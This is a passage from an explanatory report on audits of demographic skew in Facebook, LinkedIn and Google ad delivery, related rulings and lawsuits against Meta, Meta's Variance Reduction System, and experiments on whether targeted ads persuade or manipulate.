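LinkedIn may still have shown the two ads quite unevenly, because the 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −1 to +12 points. With four times as many viewers and the same shares, Z would double to 3.2 and the gap would be significant. The formula also assumes that viewers are independent. That assumption fails when someone sees both ads, and only LinkedIn knows how often this happens.

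### Pictures that only a machine could see

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to find out which parts of an ad affect its delivery. They began with one ad for bodybuilding and another for cosmetics, and targeted neither by gender. When the ads contained only a link and a blank image, men were 48% of those who saw the bodybuilding ad and 40% of those who saw the cosmetics ad. Adding a headline and text made little difference. When they added pictures, more than 75% of the bodybuilding ad's viewers were men and more than 90% of the cosmetics ad's viewers were women.

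The skew was there from the start of each ad's run, which suggests that Facebook did not learn it from the first people to click. In another trial, the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, and within an hour the proportions of men and women shown each ad had reversed. Men's and women's click rates did not change significantly, so their reactions are unlikely to have caused the reversal.

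The researchers made the pictures 98% transparent to test whether software was classifying them. A person sees a white square, but the file still contains the picture's data. The researchers used five pictures they expected to appeal to men and five they expected to appeal to women, each in a visible and an invisible version.

When every adult in the United States was eligible, the audience for ads with masculine pictures was 58% male, compared with 44% for ads with feminine pictures. The skew was the same, within the margin of error, when the pictures were invisible to people. In a smaller audience built from random phone numbers, the figures were 43% for masculine pictures and 39% for feminine ones. The most likely explanation is that, before anyone has responded to an ad, Facebook's software analyses its picture to predict who will. This would also explain how an ad can miss part of its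 audience from the first hour.

### Job and housing ads on Facebook

Skewed delivery of cosmetics ads has few consequences, but US law prohibits discrimination in advertising jobs, housing and credit. Ali and colleagues therefore advertised 11 kinds of job, with links to real listings. Each job had five versions of the ad, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no person at all. All 55 ads ran for the same 24 hours with the same audience and bidding strategy. The largest differences, with the five versions of each ad combined, were these:

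| Job advertised | Who saw the ads |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry worker | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi driver | 75% Black |
| Janitor | more than 65% women, more than 75% Black |

Competition from other advertisers can't explain these differences, because all the ads competed for the same people at the same time. Something about the ads, such as their wording, picture or linked page, led Facebook to show them to different people. The design doesn't show which mattered most.

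The researchers also advertised cheap and expensive homes, to rent and to buy. White people made up an estimated 27% of those who saw an ad for luxury rentals and 49% of those who saw one for cheap houses to buy. A comparison ad that simply linked to Google's home page had an audience much like the luxury ad's, so by that measure Facebook showed the ad for cheap houses to an unusually white audience. Measured against an even split, the luxury ad would instead look heavily skewed and the cheap one fair. The audiences differed little by gender.

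These figures come from a few ads that researchers wrote themselves. They are good evidence that Facebook's ad delivery could produce large skews, but they can't be used to estimate the average skew of lumber-industry ads or how many real employers were affected.

### Whether qualifications or interest explain the skew

A platform could argue that a skewed audience for lumber job ads is accurate because more men than women are qualified for the work and want it. This argument has some legal force, since Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination, allows employers to prefer applicants who meet a genuine requirement of the job. The tests by Ali and colleagues did not control for qualifications.

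Imana and colleagues designed their 2021 study to deal with this. They paired ads for the same kind of job at two companies whose existing staff differ in gender:

| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 98% of drivers are men | Instacart: more than half of drivers are women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all staff are women | Netflix: 35% of technical staff are women |
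| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: women are 17.9% of sales staff at car dealers | Reeds Jewelers: women are 62% of sales staff at jewellers |

Someone who can deliver a pizza can usually deliver groceries, so qualifications shouldn't explain a difference in who sees the two ads. The wording and pictures were also neutral. If the platform still showed the Instacart ad to relatively more women, it would be reproducing the existing gender split between the two workforces.

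Facebook did this in all nine runs, three for each pair of jobs. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine runs showed no significant skew, and the ninth was barely significant and in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected. Even if LinkedIn's delivery were perfectly even, there would be a 37% chance of at least one significant result in nine tests. LinkedIn's results are less certain than Facebook's because fewer people saw some of the ads, but they suggest that a large platform can deliver job ads without the strong skew seen on Facebook.

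The advertiser's instructions to the platform could also have caused the gaps. In these runs, the researchers had asked for conversions, which leads the platform to look for likely applicants. When they instead asked Facebook to show the ads to as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of nine runs. Employers who choose the conversion setting may therefore add to the skew, but Facebook's system produces much of it even without that setting.

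Matching the jobs rules out differences in qualifications as an explanation for the skew, but not differences in interest. Women might be more likely to click on an Instacart ad because they know other women who drive for the company, or because they shop there. The model's predictions could then be well calibrated even though delivery is skewed.

Even if interest differs, the size of the skew is a poor guide to the size of the difference. Suppose an ad's auction score is 0.020 for men and 0.018 for women because the model predicts that women are 10% less likely to respond. If the best rival's score is equally likely to fall at any point between 0.015 and 0.025, the ad wins 50% of the auctions for men and 30% of those for women, which cuts women's impressions by 40% relative to men's.

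The invisible pictures are the best evidence that differences in interest don't fully explain who is shown an ad. Men and women saw the same white square, so they could not have reacted differently to a picture in it, but Facebook's system predicted that they would. The case is artificial, though, and the same prediction might well have been right for a visible picture of a bodybuilder.

How much accuracy matters depends partly on the purpose of the ad. Few people lose anything important if Facebook shows hip-hop albums mainly to Black users and country music mainly to white users, as it did in another of the tests by Ali and colleagues. With job ads, a prediction that is accurate on average can shut out people who differ from the average. A woman who would like to work in a lumber yard may never see the ad because other women have ignored similar ones. She can't easily find out about it,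 because Facebook users have no way to see the ads shown to other people that compares with buying a magazine aimed at other readers and looking at its job pages.

### College ads and the faces in them

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied the matched design to race. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. Studies have found that students at for-profit colleges default on more loans and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. If Meta's system learned from past enrolment and advertising, it might steer Black users towards the riskier for-profit colleges.

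The researchers chose three pairs of colleges, each with one for-profit and one public college. All six offered online degrees and most admitted the great majority of applicants, which limited the influence of location and school grades. The pair with the largest contrast was Strayer University, where 79% of students were Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% were. Each ad ran for 24 hours with a $50 budget to a list of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters, and the researchers repeated every test with the places swapped.

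The researchers began with neutral ads that used the same headline and showed a campus or a logo. In all six runs, the for-profit college's ad had a larger share of Black viewers than the public college's, and the difference was significant in five. They then used ads that the colleges had run themselves. The for-profit colleges' ads showed mostly Black faces and the public colleges' ads mostly white ones, so the researchers picked one typical ad for each college. The skew grew for all three pairs and was significant for each. In one comparison of Strayer and Colorado State, the gap in the share of Black viewers rose from 7 to 11 percentage points.

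This suggests Meta's system picks up cues about race from the people in an ad and adds to the effect of the advertiser's choice. But the colleges' own ads also differed from the neutral ones in wording and design, so the faces may not explain the whole increase. To isolate the effect of a face, researchers would have to change only the person in the picture.

In a third set of tests, the researchers paired ads for public universities with ads for DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Black users were 52% of those who saw DeVry's ad and 44% of those who saw Colorado State's. The ads for Grand Canyon and Keiser also had larger shares of Black viewers than the public universities' ads, and the difference was significant for two of the three pairs. A college that has stopped aiming its ads at Black students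 may therefore still reach them disproportionately.

Familiarity is harder to rule out here than in the job tests. A Black user may be more interested in Strayer because they know a graduate. The researchers reduced this risk by avoiding elite colleges and by advertising in a state that none of the colleges depended on, but could not measure it. They argue that the reason for a difference matters less under the legal doctrine of *disparate impact*, which concerns whether an outcome differs significantly between groups. If it does, the platform has to explain and justify the difference.

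### Errors in inferred race and gender

The platforms don't report race, and some don't report gender, so most of these tests use a substitute. Ali and colleagues inferred race from where people saw the ad. They had to leave out about 10% of impressions, which went to people outside the expected places, perhaps because they were travelling or had moved. They could not detect a Black voter from Raleigh who saw the ad while visiting Charlotte, and would have counted that person as white.

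Random errors of this kind tend to make skew look smaller. Suppose 60% of one ad's viewers are Black and 50% of the other's, and the method misclassifies one person in ten from each group. The measured shares are then 58% and 50%, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8. A false gap would appear only if the errors affected one ad more than the other. Running both ads at once and swapping the places makes a false gap less likely.

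To protect privacy, LinkedIn's reports leave out any county where only one or two people saw the ad, which removed between 31% and 44% of impressions from the published breakdown. Imana and colleagues argue that this probably doesn't distort the result, since men and women are spread evenly across North Carolina's counties. But the smaller samples make small skews harder to detect.

Advertisers who can't build lists from voter records have to rely on the platform's own labels. Google labels people as male, female or unknown, partly by guessing from their browsing. Corpus and Koenecke note that platforms don't publish how accurate such labels are and that outside checks have given conflicting results. They used Google's labels to study a US state agency's ads for business support and found that the ads went disproportionately to users labelled male.

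People labelled unknown are more likely to be non-binary or to have little online history, which is associated with lower income. A comparison of only men and women could therefore look even while the ad misses many poorer people. The tests based on voter records include only registered voters, and their racial comparisons cover only Black and white people.

### What purchased ads cannot reveal

A paired-ad test can't identify the cause of a skew because advertisers can't see the bids and predictions behind their ads. If Meta shows the Instacart ad to more women, it may have predicted more clicks from them, or it may have bid more for them because it expected those clicks to lead to applications. Engineers would need to correct a different model in each case.

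The tests also measure only impressions or clicks, so nobody knows how many of the women who missed a lumber job ad would have applied or been hired. They may have found the same job on another site. Estimating the lost applications and hires would take an experiment that follows people for months, or access to employers' records.

A few dozen purchased ads also can't show how common skew is, because researchers choose jobs and colleges where they expect to find it. That is a sensible way to detect skew, but it gives a poor estimate of the average. The job study cost about $5,000 for three pairs of jobs, so nobody outside the companies is likely to test thousands of ads across many occupations and countries.

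The results date quickly. The Facebook job tests took place in 2019 and 2021, before Meta introduced its current ranking models. They also predate the 2022 settlement over housing ads, which led Meta to adjust how it delivered housing, job and credit ads in the United States. The college tests ran later, from April 2023 to April 2024, but those adjustments did not cover education ads.

### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

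The campaign group Global Witness took similar evidence to European regulators. It had placed ads for real jobs on Facebook in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men saw 90.9% of the ads for jobs such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of the ads for jobs such as preschool teacher. These jobs need different qualifications, which could partly or wholly explain the difference in who saw the ads. The matched pairs were designed to rule out that explanation.

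On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's ads in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a summary by the complainants' lawyers, sets out the reasoning. Showing job ads to users counts as a service under Dutch equal-treatment law, so the provider must not discriminate. Global Witness's tests were enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut.

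Meta acknowledged that gender can be one of the algorithm's inputs, but it didn't disprove that this could reinforce stereotypes. The institute held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it, and that the company had not shown it was doing either. Requiring the company to explain the result partly makes up for the limits of outside tests, because the company can see the predictions and bids. According to a report carried by the US television station KVIA, the institute said Facebook must revise the algorithm.

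France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, after a complaint from two women's organisations working with Global Witness. It ruled that Facebook's system for job ads "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The watchdog recommended measures to make job ads non-discriminatory and gave Meta three months, until January 2026, to report back, according to the fuller version of a Reuters story on LexisNexis. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that Meta rejected the decision in early November. Meta said it was assessing its options.

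Neither body is a court, but they have put Meta's defence on record, and much of it concerns targeting. In a statement quoted by MediaLaws, a spokesperson said that Meta does not let advertisers target job, housing or credit ads by gender, and that it works with outside experts on fairness. But the rulings concern delivery, the platform's choice of who in the targeted audience sees an ad. Ali and colleagues had warned in 2019 that limits on targeting could make delivery matter more, because advertisers would turn to broader audiences and leave the platform to choose among more people.

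In the United Kingdom, Global Witness asked the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the data-protection regulator to investigate. Facebook replied that its system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most. That is a fair description, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a prediction of interest can reproduce a stereotype.

### The US lawsuit over college ads

The US case closest to the paired-ad tests concerns education. On 11 February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, DC, sued Meta in the District's Superior Court. The *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that Facebook and Instagram disproportionately steer ads for for-profit colleges to Black people and ads for public colleges to white people. Imana and colleagues found the same pattern, and Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, written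 by a former employee of the group leading the case, connects their findings to the lawsuit.

The claim relies on two local laws, the DC Human Rights Act and the DC Consumer Protection Procedures Act. The Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising* reports that the court denied Meta's motion to dismiss the case in full on 24 July 2025. According to ECBAWM (2025), another of the plaintiff's law firms, Judge Yvonne Williams made the ruling, and the suit accuses Meta of providing "separate and unequal services" to Black users.

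The ruling lets the case proceed but does not find that Meta discriminated. At this stage, a US court asks whether the alleged facts would break the law if true, and the plaintiff still has to prove them.

US cases of this kind often raise the question of whether the platform or the advertiser is responsible. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for content that other people publish. In earlier litigation, Facebook argued that advertisers were wholly responsible for where, how and when their ads appeared. Ali and colleagues consider that claim misleading, because their ads reached very different people even though the targeting choices were the same. To decide whether Section 230 protects a platform, courts ask whether it contributed materially to the alleged illegality. As of 2019, no court had directly decided how that test applies to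 ad delivery.

If the college case reaches the stage where the parties must exchange evidence, the plaintiff could ask for the predicted action rates and bids behind individual ads, which no outside test can reveal.

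## Reducing demographic skew in ad delivery: tests of remedies

Two legal settlements changed how Meta handles housing ads in the United States. The 2019 settlement took sensitive targeting options away from advertisers, and the 2022 settlement also required Meta to adjust its own choice of who sees each ad. Researchers have tested both remedies, and two teams have tried a simpler one that divides an ad's budget between demographic groups.

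### Taking away sensitive options

In March 2018, four fair housing organisations sued Facebook over advertising categories that they said made it easy to discriminate, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Facebook*. The case settled a year later. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), which resolved a later case, says that since December 2019 Facebook has no longer offered housing advertisers targeting options that describe, or seem to be associated with, a group protected by the Fair Housing Act. The act covers race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. Roy Austin (2023), then Meta's vice-president of civil rights, writes in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Meta bans targeting US housing, job or credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code.

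The 2019 settlement also changed a tool called Lookalike Audiences. An advertiser gives Facebook a list of people, such as its current customers, and the tool finds other users who resemble them. Housing advertisers got a modified version, Special Ad Audiences, which was meant to find similar people without using sensitive attributes such as gender.

Other behaviour can still reveal gender, just as visits to a church's page can reveal religion. For example, a landlord's tenants might mostly follow football pages. If the tool selects people who follow such pages, and 30% of men and 10% of women on Facebook do, three quarters of the new audience will be men, even though the tool did not use gender data.

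Sapiezynski, Ghosh and three co-authors audited both tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2022). Imana and colleagues report that the audit found demographic bias in the audiences despite the changes the settlement required. The ranking models that control delivery learn from the same kinds of behaviour, so deleting gender or race from their inputs would probably not remove delivery skew either.

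### The 2022 settlement

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development had filed its own charge against Facebook on 28 March 2019, a day before the first settlement took effect. The charge covered ad delivery as well as targeting. The Justice Department took the case to court in June 2022 and filed a settlement on the same day.

Meta denied any wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. Meta's ad business earns that much in about 18 seconds at its 2025 rate.

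The settlement also required Meta to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and build a system to reduce skew by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity. If the two sides did not agree on numerical targets by December 2022, the settlement would lapse and the government could resume its case. They agreed on targets, and Meta launched the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for US housing ads in January 2023.

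### How the Variance Reduction System measures skew

For each ad, VRS compares the demographic proportions of the people who could have seen it (the *eligible ratio*) with those of the impressions it got (the *delivery ratio*).

Eligible ratio of a group = impressions of all ads, over the last 30 days, shown to members of the group in the target audience / the same figure for the whole target audience

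Delivery ratio of a group = this ad's impressions shown to the group / all this ad's impressions

The eligible ratio gives more weight to people who use Facebook and Instagram heavily. If an ad targets 1,000 men who each saw 300 ads last month and 1,000 women who each saw 200, the eligible ratio is 60% men and 40% women, although the audience is evenly split.

In this system, *variance* means half the sum of the differences between the two ratios. It is not the statistical measure of the same name.

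Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad whose eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women, but whose impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women. Its variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1. Matching the eligible audience would require moving one in ten impressions from women to men.

The calculation for race uses four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else. If the eligible ratios are 15%, 20%, 55% and 10%, and the delivery ratios are 22%, 20%, 50% and 8%, the differences add up to 14 points, and the variance is half that, 7%.

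Meta takes gender from people's profiles and leaves out those whose gender it doesn't know. It infers race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses census data to estimate how likely someone with a given surname and ZIP code is to belong to each racial group. Surnames and ZIP codes predict race imperfectly, so the true variance may not be as low as the measured one.

### How it adjusts bids

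Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe the system they built at Meta. It works in a loop:

1. Once an ad has reached enough people, VRS counts its impressions by group. It adds random noise to the counts, a technique called *differential privacy*, to make it harder to learn anything about one person.
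2. It works out which groups have received less than their eligible share.
3. When the ad is about to compete for a slot, a model looks at which groups are underserved and at an embedding that summarises the user's behaviour. The model doesn't receive the user's gender or race.
4. The model decides whether to raise the bid. In one version of the system it can also lower it. A multiplier changes the advertiser's bid, and the auction then runs as usual.
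5. VRS updates its counts with the new impressions.

Meta trained the model by reinforcement learning on past auctions. The reward is the number of new impressions in underserved groups minus the number in overserved ones. If women are underserved and men overserved, and a batch of auctions brings 30 impressions to women and 20 to men, the reward is 10. The model therefore learns which patterns of behaviour tend to go with an underserved group. Special Ad Audiences could pick up gender from football pages in a similar way, but this model uses such links to reduce skew.

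In the earlier example of a job ad with an auction score of $0.020 per impression, half the auctions for women had a rival ad scoring $0.025. A multiplier of 1.3 would raise the job ad's score to $0.026, so it would win those auctions.

### The targets

The settlement sets the share of housing ads whose variance must stay within 10% or 5% in each four-month reporting period, so it doesn't require every ad to match its eligible audience.

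| Variance allowed | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, up to 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, up to 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Almost one in five larger housing ads may therefore exceed the 10% limit for race. The ad in the four-group example has a variance of 7%, so it would meet the 10% limit but not the 5% limit. According to Austin, the outside reviewer confirmed that Meta met the agreed standards in its first two reports, both from 2023.

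### Meta's case for the design

Timmaraju and colleagues argue that an ad's eligible audience is a reasonable comparison group. The advertiser defines this audience as the people it can serve, such as those in a particular city. The targeting limits already constrain that choice, and the ranking models don't affect who qualifies. Because the audience still reflects the advertiser's preferences, the ads should stay fairly relevant.

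They also connect the standard to two common definitions of fairness. If everyone in the target audience counts as qualified to see the ad, matching the eligible ratio gives qualified people an equal chance of seeing it whatever their group, which is known as *equal opportunity*. If the audience is only a rough guess at who might be interested, the result is closer to *demographic parity*, which ignores qualifications.

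The weakness of this baseline is that it doesn't correct for skew in the audience the advertiser selects. A landlord can still upload a list of names. If 80% of the people on the list are white, and they use Facebook about as much as the rest of the list, VRS is designed to keep the ad's audience about 80% white.

Privacy was Meta's other main concern. The company wanted to reduce racial skew without recording anyone's race or letting the auction use it directly, which is why it uses estimates, adds noise and has the model work indirectly. Imana and colleagues object that Meta hasn't published how much noise it adds or how often it updates its counts. If an outsider's measurements differ from Meta's figures, the company could attribute the difference to noise.

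### Whether the system still runs

The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Neither side appears to have said publicly whether they extended the agreement or ended it early, or whether Meta has kept VRS running since that date. Corpus and Koenecke's paper, published that same month, describes VRS as a working system but could not have covered what Meta did afterwards.

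If the agreement expired on schedule, it no longer requires Meta to run VRS or report to a reviewer. The government's promise not to sue over the same allegations would also have ended, so the government could in principle bring a new case about Meta's later conduct.

Meta has also used VRS where no settlement requires it. It extended the system to US job and credit ads in October 2023 and said it would soon do the same for housing and job ads in Canada. In January 2025 it replaced the credit category with a broader one for financial products and services, according to its *2025 Out-of-cycle changes*.

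### An independent test

Imana and colleagues ran the first outside experiment on VRS. Meta applies the system to any ad the advertiser labels as housing, so the researchers bought each ad twice and labelled only one copy. Because Meta requires the label on real housing ads, they instead used six ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They expected the hair ad to go mainly to Black women and the golf ad to white men.

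Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. Its audience was 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The two copies went to different random samples so that they wouldn't bid against each other. Each ad was tested three times for gender and three times for race, making 36 pairs in total.

VRS reduced racial variance, which was above 10% for all 18 unlabelled ads and below 10% for all 18 labelled ones, including 15 below 5%. Gender variance had less room to fall, since it was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of the 18 pairs.

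The researchers couldn't see the eligible ratios that Meta used, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the labelled ads, which was 42% Black and 58% white. This is partly circular, because it assumes that VRS had the right target. But an independent check gave a similar split. Facebook had matched more white than Black voters to accounts, and the matched audience was about 43% Black and 57% white.

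The voluntary extension did much less. The researchers also labelled the hair ad as a job ad and as a credit ad:

| Label on the hair ad | Share of viewers who were Black |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

When the ad was labelled as a job or credit ad, variance stayed above 10%. The test used only one ad shown to three audiences, but it suggests that Meta held job and credit ads, which no court was checking, to a looser standard than housing ads.

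The labelled ads had less skew, but across the 36 pairs they reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people was 12.0% higher. In four of the six comparisons using the hair ad, both groups saw less of it when it was labelled. In a fifth comparison, one group saw much less of it, with no comparable increase for the other.

The two copies went to different people, so some of this gap could come from different competition from other advertisers, although random sampling makes a large, consistent bias unlikely. The housing label might also trigger other changes in Meta's system, and this design can't separate their effects from those of VRS. Results from $20 ads also may not apply to a campaign that spends $20,000.

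### Three gaps in the settlement's terms

Meta could meet every target without giving more people a chance to see an ad. Imana and colleagues identify three reasons.

The first problem is that the targets count impressions rather than people. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, half the impressions go to women and the variance from an even baseline is zero. Counting each person once would fix this.

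The targets also treat all ads above the minimum size alike, so an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Meta could therefore let the largest ads exceed the limits and still comply. The researchers tested how much this might matter using about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, which together had 1.3 billion impressions. The targets allow 19% of ads to exceed the 10% limit for race. Exempting that share at random would exempt 19% of impressions, while exempting the largest ads would exempt 79%. There is no evidence that Meta has done this, and housing ads may vary less in size than political ones. Separate targets for small and large campaigns would prevent Meta from concentrating the exemptions among the largest ads.

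The third gap is that the terms allow levelling down, which happened with the hair ad as well as in simulations.

In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for lawyers and regulators that draws on the same research, Ebadolahi (2025) adds that VRS ignores disability, national origin and combinations of characteristics. For example, an ad shown to 500 white women and 500 Black men would be evenly split by gender and by race, even though no Black women saw it.

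### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no machine learning. They split $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. For comparison, they ran one $20 ad under VRS for all four groups. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the separate campaigns reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person.

The higher cost of VRS was therefore at least partly a result of how Meta built it. One possible explanation is that VRS took a few hours to have an effect in these one-day campaigns, while a split budget applies from the first impression.

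Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, though. If it costs $15 to reach 1,000 men and $20 to reach 1,000 women, spending $10 on each group reaches 667 men and 500 women. Spending $8.57 on men and $11.43 on women would reach 571 of each. Prices can change during a campaign, so someone has to keep adjusting the budgets.

Housing and job advertisers can't split their budgets like this in practice, because the targeting limits stop them from selecting an audience by gender and they rarely know the race of their audience. Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already makes for VRS. It also has tools that automatically divide an advertiser's budget between campaigns.

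### A government campaign on Google

Corpus and Koenecke tried budget splitting on the US state agency's search ads for business support, which promoted a website with tax information, advice and grants. Women owned fewer businesses than men in the state, and the agency wanted its ads to reach both equally. The agency had Google maximise clicks in one campaign and conversions in another, with a conversion defined as a second click on a useful link.

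Advertisers on Google can't target users of unknown gender alone, but they can target them together with men or with women. Corpus and Koenecke therefore alternated between two arrangements. In one, a campaign for women ran alongside a campaign for men and unknown users. In the other, a campaign for men ran alongside one for women and unknown users. Half the initial budget went to each gender.

The original campaigns provided 31 weeks of data from April to November 2024, and the split campaigns ran for six weeks in January and February 2025. The table shows men's share of impressions among users labelled male or female, with 99% confidence intervals.

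| Campaign | Original | Split, with unknown users | Split, without unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise clicks | 55.0% (54.8–55.4) | 54.7% (53.3–56.1) | 52.2% (51.0–53.4) |
| Maximise conversions | 48.6% (48.0–49.1) | 49.4% (47.8–51.1) | 52.6% (50.8–54.3) |

Corpus and Koenecke conclude that the version with unknown users reduced skew. The evidence for this is weak in the clicks campaign, where the share of impressions changed by only 0.3 points, which chance could easily explain. Scaled up to the original campaign, that change would mean about 400 more women, compared with more than 4,000 for the version without unknown users. In the conversions campaign, leaving out unknown users turned a slight skew towards women into a larger one towards men.

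Spending was easier to control than delivery. In the clicks campaign, men's share of spending fell from 56.3% to 53.2% when users of unknown gender were included, and to 49.9% when they were excluded. Even with equal spending, men received more impressions because women cost more to reach.

The cost per 1,000 impressions rose as targeting became finer, from the original campaign to the split that included users of unknown gender to the split that excluded them. Including these users narrowed the price gap between men and women. The agency could therefore pay somewhat more and keep everyone eligible, or pay more still and exclude users of unknown gender to get a greater shift in the clicks campaign.

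Imana and colleagues found that splitting a budget saved money compared with VRS, whereas Corpus and Koenecke compared splitting with an ordinary campaign. Both findings can be right if splitting costs more than an ordinary campaign but less than VRS.

The Google study also ran the old and new campaigns in different seasons instead of randomly assigning people or days to them. More men than usual may search for business grants in January, for example, which would hide part of the effect.

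### Who should pay

Advertisers pay the extra cost of VRS but can't see it. At the average increase that Imana and colleagues measured, an advertiser would need $22.40 to reach as many people as $20 reached before. If it keeps to $20, users also lose out, because some who would have seen the ad for the flat or the job no longer do.

The platform's pricing rule could change this. In the auction with the job ad, the rival would have won without VRS and paid $0.020, the job ad's score. When VRS lifts the job ad above the rival, the usual second-price rule charges the employer $0.025, which is more than its original bid. The platform would then earn half a cent more from the slot than without VRS. If it capped the price at the employer's original bid, it would still earn $0.020, and the loss would fall on the rival, which would miss an impression it valued more than the employer did. Meta hasn't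 published how it prices ads that VRS has boosted.

Advertisers have their own legal duties, and Meta requires them to certify that their housing ads comply with anti-discrimination law. But in the Justice Department's announcement of the settlement, Demetria McCain of the housing department said that housing providers are not the only ones who must obey fair housing laws. An employer or landlord that chose a neutral audience didn't cause the skew and cannot correct it.

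A platform that had to pay for reducing skew might raise prices for all advertisers to cover the cost, or become less willing to carry housing and job ads. Spreading the cost across all advertisers still seems fairer than charging only those who offer homes and jobs. Making the platform pay would also give it a reason to look for cheaper methods, which it lacks when it can meet its targets at advertisers' expense. Imana and colleagues suggest either requiring that the number of impressions not fall or changing the auction's scoring or pricing so that the platform shares the cost.

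The state agency on Google, by contrast, set its own goal of an even split and could reasonably pay something to achieve it. Platform rules can still prevent this. Google gives non-profit organisations free advertising but caps their bids at $2.00 per click. Corpus and Koenecke recommend removing the cap because it can stop ads from reaching groups that cost more to reach, such as women.

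## Whether targeted ads persuade, manipulate or leave buyers worse off: randomised experiments

Who sees an ad matters only if the ad affects them. Randomised experiments have measured clicks and purchases far more often than whether ads leave people better or worse off.

### Persuasion, manipulation and relevance

An ad can change what someone does without manipulating them. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence another person's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Persuasion offers reasons or appeals that the person can recognise and weigh, while coercion takes away the acceptable alternatives.

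A shop that makes a real offer of 20% off until Friday is persuading its customers, but it is manipulating them if it works out which ones panic at deadlines and shows only those customers a countdown that secretly restarts.

Platforms mostly measure an ad's relevance by how likely someone is to respond, so a betting ad can be highly relevant to a man who is trying to give up gambling. Showing it to him late at night, when he finds it hardest to resist, would make it more relevant by that measure and more manipulative. *Online Manipulation* (2019), a longer article by the same three authors, discusses press reports that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Facebook denied offering tools to target people by their emotional state.

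Some philosophers reject the idea that manipulation has to be hidden. One account defines it as careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a certain effect and doesn't care whether the other person has good reason to go along with it. A clear enough label could end manipulation if manipulation must be hidden, but on the careless-influence account a labelled ad could still be manipulative, and so could a system trained only to raise clicks.

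An experiment can show whether an ad changed people's behaviour and whether they noticed the attempt to influence them. It is harder to show that the ad exploited a weakness, because the researchers would need to know beforehand which participants had it.

### How much ads change what people buy

People who clicked on eBay's search ads often went on to buy something, which made the ads look very profitable. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) tested this with large field experiments at eBay, reported in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. Ads on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. Without an ad, someone who types "eBay" into a search engine can click the ordinary result. On other searches, the ads won over new and infrequent customers, but most of the money was spent on ads shown to frequent customers who would have bought anyway, so the average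 return was negative.

Facebook ads show a similar gap between the sales that follow an ad and the sales it causes. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 randomised trials that US advertisers ran between November 2019 and March 2020. The median trial lasted 30 days and covered about 7.3 million people. The paper expresses lift as a percentage of the conversions that would have happened without the ads.

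The researchers then tried to estimate the same lifts without using the control groups, as an advertiser who had run no trial would have to. They compared people who had seen the ads with similar people who had not. One method matched people with a similar chance of seeing the ad, and a newer one used machine learning to adjust for differences between the two groups. Both used more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. The table gives the median lifts.

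| Action | Randomised trial | Machine-learning adjustment | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
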